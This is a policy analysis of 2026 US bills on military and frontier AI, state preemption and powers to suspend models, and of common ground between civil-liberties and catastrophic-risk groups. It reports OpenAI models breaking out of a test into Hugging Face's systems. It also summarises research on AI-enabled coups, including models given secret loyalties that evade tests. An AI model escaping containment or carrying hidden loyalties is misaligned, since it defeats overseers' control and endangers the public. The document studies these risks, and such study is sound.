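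In early June, Senator Elissa Slotkin said she expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her proposal in its initial draft of the defence bill. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The committee finished its version on 10 June, and Slotkin announced that it included her act and would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans. But she voted against the bill in committee because of its cost and the war in Iran.

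Slotkin's announcement overstates what survived. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found that the committee mostly followed a different bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced on 8 June. That bill was less specific about domestic surveillance than the proposals from other Democratic senators, including Slotkin's. In its summary of the bill it approved, the Senate Armed Services Committee mentions "prohibited uses" of AI but doesn't say that surveillance is one of them.

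The committee was much more detailed about weapons. It kept a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the department would have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. Republicans accepted all of these provisions in the draft. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

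MeriTalk describes a rival bill that would have barred the department from using AI to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. Buying data from a broker usually violates no federal privacy law, so the bill could have left that loophole open. Slotkin's wording about the origin of the data avoids this problem.

The House took a lighter approach. Its armed services committee told the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons and military AI and left most of the details to the department. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the new guidelines would also have to cover AI systems that recommend targets or help plan operations. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing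 the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft, so negotiators had to choose between two quite different approaches to military AI.

The nine division titles in the 8 December text do not show which approach won. On surveillance, the provisions to look for are Slotkin's requirement of an individual legal basis and her coverage of data from any source. A general instruction to respect privacy or obey existing law would add little, because the Pentagon had already told Anthropic it wanted only lawful uses.

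### Who lobbied for the limits

On 3 June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of advanced AI, wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. They asked that a human operator approve every target, with enough time and information to make a real judgment. They quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had recently said that humans must make decisions over life and death. They did not mention surveillance or endorse Slotkin's bill by name.

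The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the coalition's letter on Section 702 two days earlier. It clearly cared about both subjects, but it raised surveillance with the leaders of Congress and autonomous weapons with the armed services committees. Separating them makes tactical sense, because a short letter with one request is easier to act on, and a Republican who agrees with Vance about weapons may not want to limit intelligence work.

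Neither the major civil-liberties groups nor FLI and Encode seem to have campaigned publicly for Slotkin's bill. The civil-liberties groups may have preferred to focus on Section 702 and the data broker loophole, where a reform would bind every agency. They may also have disliked the phrase "legal basis", which is a much weaker requirement than the court order they were asking for. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) did call for limits in the defence bill, but its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a broad progressive think tank that belongs to neither community.

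This was a missed opportunity for the coalition. In March the two communities had publicly agreed that AI-powered surveillance needed legal limits, and the defence bill offered a way to enact some of them. By June the AI groups' visible lobbying was about weapons, and the surveillance wording came out weaker. We can't tell whether a joint campaign would have prevented this. The AI groups did not clearly win on weapons either. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they had criticised as undefined, but added requirements to explain what it meant.

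### What the June memorandum changed

The three AI organisations had also warned that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, "can be rewritten anytime, with no vote in Congress". Two days later, on 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in which he told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The department had last updated it in January 2023, under President Biden.

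Liang reports the order but does not say what the new version must contain. The memorandum therefore did not itself allow any new kind of weapon, but it put the existing limits in doubt. Hegseth's January order on AI contracts suggests that a new directive would be looser, but the directive is about weapons, so a new version would not directly change what the Pentagon may do with purchased data.

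The memorandum made the differences between the bills matter more. Slotkin's text requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so the Pentagon could not loosen that requirement by issuing a new version. The Senate committee's version would write the existing review process into law, which would protect it in a similar way. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and lists issues for it to consider, which would leave Hegseth's department to write most of its own limits.

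## The 2026 federal bills on frontier AI

In 2025 Congress rejected a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place. In June 2026 two House members proposed national rules for frontier developers in return for a three-year limit on state laws. Advocates now had to decide what kind of federal regulator they would accept, a question they could avoid while they were campaigning against the moratorium.

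Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft was for public comment and had not yet been formally introduced. Two more members from each party backed it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

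### What the draft would have required

Most of the draft's 269 pages are about other subjects, such as AI education, job statistics and cybersecurity. Its rules on frontier AI cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a developer of such a model with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to:

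- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish its risk assessments when it released a new model
- report safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger
- hire a government-licensed auditor to check its precautions every six months

Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but the penalties could be far higher. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, so one that went 100 days without an auditor could owe $100 million. State attorneys general could ask to see the companies' confidential reports and sue to enforce the rules.

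Auditors would judge whether a company had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were good enough. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Müller and Spielkamp object to such calculations because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The draft also excluded any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an auditor would not have to consider what the military might lawfully do with a model. European rights groups had fought a similar exemption for national security in the EU's AI Act.

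If an auditor found the precautions inadequate, the government would have had no clear power to make the company improve them or hold back the model.

The duties on companies and the limit on states would both have expired after three years. The limit would have taken effect at once, but companies would have had up to a year to publish a plan and hire an auditor. California's requirement to publish a safety framework could therefore have stopped applying as much as a year before the federal one began.

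### Testing the line on a biased lending model

The draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", including small models that the federal rules would not cover. Development meant everything a developer did before releasing a model, such as choosing its training goals, training it and deciding whether it was safe enough. States could still have regulated how people deployed and used AI, and enforced general laws not specifically about developing it.

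Suppose a software company trains a model on a bank's old loan decisions, which favoured white applicants. The model learns to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race, and the company sells it to other banks. A state could respond with several kinds of rule:

- **No lender may discriminate by race.** This applies with or without AI, so it would survive.
- **A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must check its decisions for bias.** This regulates the use of a model, so it would probably survive.
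- **A company must test a lending model for bias before selling it.** This regulates development, so the draft would block it.

Some laws cover both the development and the deployment of AI. Texas, for example, forbids doing either with the intent to discriminate, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The draft would probably have blocked Texas's ban on development but not its ban on deployment.

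The rule on banks is less secure than it looks. A bank doesn't need to see the training data to estimate whether its model rejects Black applicants more often, and it can stop using a model that does. But it may need the developer's help to repair the model, and the developer could then argue that the state was telling it how to train its models. If the bank adjusts the model's weights itself, it also becomes a developer under the draft, and a rule about how it makes those adjustments would be a rule on development.

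Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever legislators call it. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. The rule on banks should still survive this test, because a bank could comply by changing suppliers or having people make the decisions.

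*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the stronger claim that bias cannot be fixed after development and often cannot be proved without the developer's records. ARI has a good point about fixing bias but overstates the difficulty of proving it. Rejection rates can reveal a disparity, and a court can order a developer to produce its records. The more serious loss is that, under the bill, a state could no longer require a test before a model was used to reject anyone.

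### Which state laws the draft would have displaced

The draft does not list state laws, but its sponsors named several in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The table compares the sponsors' notes with the probable effect of the draft's text.

| State law | Sponsors' notes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | "Federalize" | Displaced, with similar federal duties |
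| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempt | Displaced, with no equivalent for most developers |
| California's SB 942, on marking AI-made content | Preempt in part | Partly displaced, with voluntary standards instead |
| Texas's AI law | Not named | Rules on development displaced |
| Colorado's SB 189, which replaced its 2024 law | Not named | Displaced, according to Bullock |
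| State laws on chatbots and children | Not named | Uncertain if companies must retrain a model to comply |
| Illinois's ban on discriminatory use of AI in hiring | Not named | Probably kept, because it governs employers |
| General laws on civil rights, labour and privacy | Preserve | Kept |

The draft would have displaced more than laws on catastrophic risk, as its sponsors acknowledged. They thought AB 2013 burdened small and open-source developers because it applies to developers of any size. xAI was already challenging AB 2013 in court, so the draft would have given the company much of what it wanted.

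The effect on chatbot laws is less clear. DLA Piper (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026) expects laws on companion chatbots to be unaffected, while Bullock thinks some could be preempted because a company can realistically comply only by changing how it trains the chatbot. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so neither reading has a direct precedent.

### What the opponents wanted to protect

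The ACLU warned that the draft could block privacy, antidiscrimination and AI safety laws. The group had taken no recorded position on SB 53, but it now defended the states' power to pass such laws. Its complaint that Congress would give companies a "blank check to deploy these technologies" fits the draft less well, because states would have kept their power to regulate deployment.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the draft left out civil-rights protections. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs its technology centre, said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. She warned that faulty AI could shut people out of jobs and housing or lead to wrongful imprisonment. Narrower preemption would protect more state laws but would not add the federal civil-rights protections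 she wanted.

Montoya-Boyer was speaking at a press conference that ARI organised. ARI also published a letter against preemption from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states. Its own argument focused mostly on people whom AI could harm now. It argued that states might be unable to stop developers from building software that suppresses wages or chatbots that encourage self-harm. ARI said it would not oppose a federal law merely for being modest, but that this one would turn the minimum standards set by states into a maximum.

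On 18 June more than 130 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter that describes preemption as the heart of the proposal and adds that "the rest is wrapping". The signatories included the AI Now Institute, Access Now and the service employees' union, as well as the Alliance for Secure AI, which works on catastrophic risk. They thought the rules on audits and transparency were worth passing on their own, so the Alliance was endorsing the idea of federal safety rules while rejecting preemption.

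The signatories argued that companies can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training, so almost any rule about what a model may do is also a rule about its development. Their examples were instructions for a biological weapon, images of child abuse and an algorithm that refuses loans because of race. The argument combined both communities' concerns, but it goes too far because companies can also filter a model's answers or limit who may use it, even if the signatories are right that these are weaker defences.

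The signatories made a better point about the cost of litigation. A company could claim that almost any AI law regulates development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court ruled. However, they were wrong to say the preemption was no narrower than before. The 2025 moratorium would have covered laws on the use of AI and lasted ten years.

The ACLU, EFF, EPIC and CDT did not sign, and neither did the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode or the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). EPIC's general position was clear enough from its testimony on a privacy bill. *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* called weak rules with broad preemption worse than no federal privacy law at all. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed the June draft.

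### The case for fixing the draft

Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at the research institute LawAI, also opposed the draft as written. But he called it the best federal framework yet proposed, and thought critics who rejected it outright were underestimating the urgency.

His main argument is that the federal government should start regulating AI now, even with modest rules, because it cannot acquire the staff and experience for complex regulation in a few months. He thinks AI may seriously affect national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If that calls for complex regulation, he argues, only the federal government has the money, expertise and authority to carry it out.

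Bullock also thinks the draft would have improved on the state laws it replaced. For example, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California can do little about this, but the draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks.

Illinois's audits have a similar weakness. The law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for frontier AI. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could write detailed standards, check auditors for conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence.

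This is a good argument for federal licensing, but the draft would not have removed the bad incentive, because developers would still have chosen and hired their auditors. It would also have protected licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even though fear of being sued is one of the few things that might keep an Illinois auditor honest. Keeping auditors honest would have depended almost entirely on the department's willingness to revoke licences. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown little interest in AI safety, but thinks it would still be useful to have the legal powers ready for someone who did.

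Bullock wanted two gaps in the federal rules filled. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, while Senator Grassley's bill would also protect people who report serious dangers even when no law is broken. Bullock also wanted the draft to include a clear way to make companies act on an auditor's findings. Trahan's office had signalled that it might accept both changes.

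Bullock considered preemption the more serious defect, mainly because it would block laws that states had not yet written. He thought that as AI became more dangerous, states might be willing to pass measures that would have seemed extreme in 2026. A three-year bar would prevent this at the worst time, and Congress might not update its own rules. He would accept preemption that displaced only state laws on the same subjects as the federal ones, and he expected most of the AI safety community to support or at least tolerate such a bill. The Leadership Conference would still have had reason to object, because a law written around catastrophic risk would do nothing about discrimination.

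### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department showed that it could already remove a model from the market. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, because a public service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign. Checking would probably have meant collecting identity documents from far more people than the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have affected.

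Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the June measures as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an order removed two Anthropic models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

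All this happened even though President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up only a voluntary programme and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The programme let companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but a company that had seen Anthropic lose its product overnight might not feel free to refuse. In November The Information reported that the administration would not release information about the testing framework, so outsiders could not check what a model had to do to pass or whether officials treated every company alike.

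The June order may have been justified. Bullock says this depends on how serious the security problem was, and people disagreed about that. He objects that officials improvised, using a law written for other purposes and giving Anthropic no due process. The same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business in February, partly because of its public criticism. No public evidence shows that the June order was further retaliation, but the public had little way to rule that out.

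To the catastrophic-risk community, the episode showed that the government could act against a dangerous model but had no reliable procedure for doing so. Civil-liberties groups saw it as an example of the broad discretion they usually oppose.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

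The FRONTIER Act would require reports of serious incidents. Three of the bill's four definitions of a serious incident require no actual harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One of these is loss of control of a model, which would probably include a model's escape from a test.

The new bill kept the safety plans and audits but made the duties depend on a company's size. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Smaller developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue, would need a yearly check that they were following their own plans. The bill dropped the whistleblower protection that Bullock had wanted strengthened.

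The limit on state laws became much narrower. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports. They could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. A state could also require a company to test its lending model for racial bias before selling it, and AB 2013 should survive, because neither concerns catastrophic risk.

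The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. This is close to the exchange Bullock had said he could accept. The concessions would now come mainly from catastrophic-risk groups, which would give up the state laws they had won in exchange for federal rules, while rights groups would keep nearly all the state laws they cared about. Unlike the limit in the June draft, the clause has no expiry date.

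### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act also gave the commerce secretary a new power to suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to believe that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A suspension could cover training and internal use as well as public release. It would work as follows:

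1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the secretary decides that the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing before the secretary or an officer the secretary appoints. The secretary must show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the request.
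3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

The secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and publish final orders, with sensitive details removed. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so deliberately.

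These are substantial limits compared with the June order, but a company could not ask a judge to review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The exception is for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional, which might not cover a claim that the secretary had used it to punish a critic. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have caused the same shutdown and ended before ordinary court review was possible.

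The bill would forbid anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. But an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The rule might not cover an export restriction based on a smaller cyber risk, or a designation like the Pentagon's, which was about contract terms. A stronger clause would cover any order that takes a frontier model off the market, whatever the stated reason.

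### How each side received the FRONTIER Act

Whitford reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) that the sponsors had responded to critics who thought the earlier preemption too broad. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The joint opposition in June therefore seems to have won concessions, particularly for groups that defend state civil-rights and child-safety laws.

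Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave the bill a mixed reception in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The ACLU, EFF, EPIC and CDT do not seem to have publicised detailed responses. Their silence matters more here than on most bills because the power to suspend a model raises questions of due process and free speech that these groups understand better than anyone else in the coalition.

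*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident. In early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

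### The September letter to the Senate

On 16 September 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders about what a federal law should contain. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), describes advanced AI as a "catastrophic and plausibly existential" danger. The signatories made three main demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent auditors should test advanced models, including those that companies use only internally.
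- Federal law should be a floor that states can exceed.

They went further than the FRONTIER Act on the first demand and rejected its preemption of state safety laws. They also mentioned whistleblower protection and further safety rules for children's chatbots, but did not include these in their minimum demands.

FLI, Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Alliance for Secure AI and the CAIS Action Fund signed. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, Demand Progress's lobbying arm and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT, the AI Now Institute and the Leadership Conference did not.

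The signatory closest to a civil-liberties group was Public Knowledge, which works on free expression and competition online, so the letter is at best a borderline case of cooperation between the two communities. It is better evidence that the catastrophic-risk community had kept the consumer, children's and good-government allies it gained in 2025.

Some civil-liberties groups may never have received an invitation, but they also had reasons to hesitate over the text. The signatories asked for strong government powers without asking for court review, written reasons or protection against political misuse, and they did not mention discrimination or surveillance. A week later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, in a case where the ACLU, CDT and EFF had all opposed the government. It would have been awkward for these groups to ask that same government to set binding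 rules for AI companies, with no stated limits. Adding a sentence that called for independent review of official decisions would have required little compromise from the other signatories.

### Anthropic's draft and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require auditors to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

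Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only after persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a much stronger check than the FRONTIER Act's, and civil-liberties groups might like it. Someone worried about catastrophe may see it as a dangerous delay, since a judge could need days to understand a technical dispute while the model remained available. Officials had acted against Anthropic twice in four months, so the company had obvious reasons to want this protection, but that doesn't make the protection a bad idea.

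In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the much more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. By then Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

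The major civil-liberties groups do not seem to have taken a public position on either proposal. A ban might appeal to them because it would give officials less choice over which companies to favour. But enforcing it would probably require monitoring large data centres and finding out what their customers were training. That would revive the argument about privacy and computing power on a larger scale.

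### Who could stop a model, and when a judge could intervene

The proposals differ most on how far to trust officials in an emergency.

| Measure | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | No standard written for AI models | No special procedure |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody, at least not clearly | Not applicable | Could order a company to meet the Act's duties |
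| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review only after a final order |
| September letter | Not specified | Binding standards, not yet written | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Approval before the model is blocked |

Catastrophic-risk researchers have proposed some limits of their own. Sastry and colleagues recommended judicial review of controls on computing power, and Bullock wants Congress to replace improvised orders with a defined legal process. EFF has objected to vague shutdown powers and to punishing a company for its speech, but civil-liberties groups do not seem to have proposed a procedure for suspending a model.

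In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar rule for AI could let the commerce secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval within two weeks to keep the suspension in force. The secretary could still act within hours, and a company that suspected retaliation would not have to wait 45 days to make its case. This rule would give each community most of what it says it wants, but neither seems to have campaigned for one like it.

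## Concentrated power as common ground

Both communities say they fear concentrated power, but neither campaigned to require a judge's approval for emergency orders. They may have different kinds of power in mind. AI Now writes mostly about companies, and the ACLU mostly about the state. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry that AI could help a few people take over both, or leave no human in control of either.

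### Control by a few companies

The AI Now Institute came to the issue of concentrated power through its research on the industry. Its co-director Amba Kak said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the institute's annual reports had become more openly political over time, and that the 2023 report named "concentrated tech power as the key challenge".

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) bases the argument on the technology's history. Around 2012, it became clear that researchers could improve models simply by using more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and Meta had plenty of both. The newer companies that seemed likely to challenge them soon needed their money. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Company laboratories also dominate the leading conferences, which gives them influence over what researchers study.

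The other half of the argument is that employers, banks and immigration agencies use AI on people who often can't refuse it, see how it works or challenge its decisions. Each new system therefore shifts some power to whoever deploys it. AI Now concludes that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

*Artificial Power* also says that AI often fails at basic tasks, a claim that has dated quickly. Its main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, as it points out, and a company will have more power if its AI works well. But it also treats talk of human-level AI as a myth that helps the companies claiming to build it. Recent AI progress therefore strengthens the case *Artificial Power* makes against those companies, but weakens one of its reasons for distrusting the catastrophic-risk community.

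### Surveillance that needs fewer people

Civil-liberties groups are concerned first with the state's power to punish. A government that knows enough about people can find a reason to investigate almost anyone, so these groups want someone outside the police to approve searches in advance. Agencies can avoid that check by buying data, which AI has made easy to analyse, so the groups also want them to get a court's approval before buying it. In a YouGov poll that Demand Progress cited in its March letter on surveillance, 80% of Americans wanted the government to get a warrant before such purchases.

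The cost of analysis used to limit surveillance, and so did the need for people to carry it out. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees, besides its informers, in a country of 16 million. A state that watches people this way depends on many employees, any of whom may refuse an order or, like Edward Snowden, tell the public. Software that reads messages and compiles profiles will do neither unless someone has designed it to.

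### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Older writing on catastrophic risk mostly described an AI system suddenly seizing control for itself. Two works from 2025 describe other ways most people could lose power.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people using AI to take over a country. Today, anyone who attempts a coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

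Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the models could act on it after the government and military came to rely on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. They conclude that even an established democracy could fall this way. They want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and several institutions with access to the best models, so that each can check the others.

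The argument depends on AI being able to replace most of the people needed for a coup. AI agents can already do a good deal of hacking and planning, but they can't yet keep physical control of a capital city.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without anyone plotting it. Its premise is that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, that need weakens. A company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Something similar happens in some oil states, where rulers can pay for an army without taxing the public.

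Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence in this way without any single dramatic advance in AI, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. They think preventing it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, since progress in AI needs chip factories, electricity and investors. The problem is more serious for Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 scenario, in which AI weakens economic and political systems until they may collapse. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the economy in their scenario may work very well but benefit fewer and fewer people.

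### The mechanism they share

The four arguments have different villains, and one has none.

| Argument | Who gains power | Main premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | A few technology companies | Only they have enough data and computing power, and people can't opt out of the results | Challenge the companies and the kind of AI they build |
| State surveillance | Police and intelligence agencies | AI makes it cheap to analyse data that agencies can get without a judge | Require a court's approval |
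| AI-enabled coup | A few officials or executives | AI can replace the people who might have refused to help | Let no small group control the best systems |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Protect human influence over institutions |

The last three share a mechanism in which powerful people or institutions no longer need much cooperation from everyone else. A surveillance programme can do without most of its analysts, a coup without soldiers, and an economy without workers. AI Now's argument overlaps with this where it describes companies using AI to weaken workers' bargaining power. The rest of it describes a public that depends on a few companies, which is nearly the reverse.

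Both groups worry about concentrated power, but that doesn't give them a shared remedy. A warrant requirement restrains an agency that obeys the law, but it would hardly stop someone overthrowing the government. Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce their power and might make a coup harder. It could also speed up gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes companies to replace people with AI.

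### The case for one broad coalition

Supporters of a broad coalition think the common source of the danger matters more than disagreements about what AI is. A few companies decide which models to build and release, and everyone else bears the risk. This is true whether the models crudely imitate human writing or are close to surpassing human intelligence. A crude system can do great harm if someone lets it control weapons, and a highly intelligent one could do more. People who hold either view can therefore agree that these companies should be restrained.

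Tools such as liability for harm, competition law, copyright suits and limits on computing power would help both sides. Each side also has something the other lacks. Present-harms researchers know how companies use their power and have long experience of debunking hype. The catastrophic-risk community brings urgency and examines how companies develop AI as well as how customers use it.

Demand Progress holds a version of this view. According to a short biography of its AI adviser published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Demand Progress believes that everyone worried about AI "is on the same side" whatever their reasons, and that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety hurts both. It has acted on this by organising several of the letters that members of both communities signed.

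The argument is persuasive as long as the coalition wants to stop companies from doing something. The example its supporters cite was also an effort to stop something. Campaigners delayed experiments in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The argument is less useful when the government is the threat, or when the remedy would give it more power. A broad coalition can also make its members less candid, because each has a reason to keep quiet about ideas its allies would find strange or alarming.

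### If preventing catastrophe needs central power

The most serious objection to an alliance against concentrated power comes from within the catastrophic-risk tradition. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* was cited in FLI's 2023 pause letter, argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that we might survive some technologies only with far more policing and global government than we have now.

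Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and we don't know how to uninvent a technology. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons needed only glass, metal and a battery, which governments could hardly have banned.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation as long as three conditions hold: states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no global authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction if they could. Suppose one person in a million would use a homemade weapon that could destroy a city. That is about 8,000 people worldwide, and police who caught 99% of them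 in time would still miss about 80. Ordinary policing would miss far more, because it mostly punishes crimes afterwards.

The Next Web (2019) lists the four ways Bostrom considers of making such a world safe:

- restrict technological development
- change the range of people's motives
- establish extremely effective preventive policing
- establish effective global governance

The third could mean that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI looks for signs of danger. The ACLU would strongly oppose such a proposal.

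Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He adds that this reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Critics often overstate his position as a call for mass surveillance. In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a defender points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in a particular case, where one malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom still takes the hypothesis seriously, because he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

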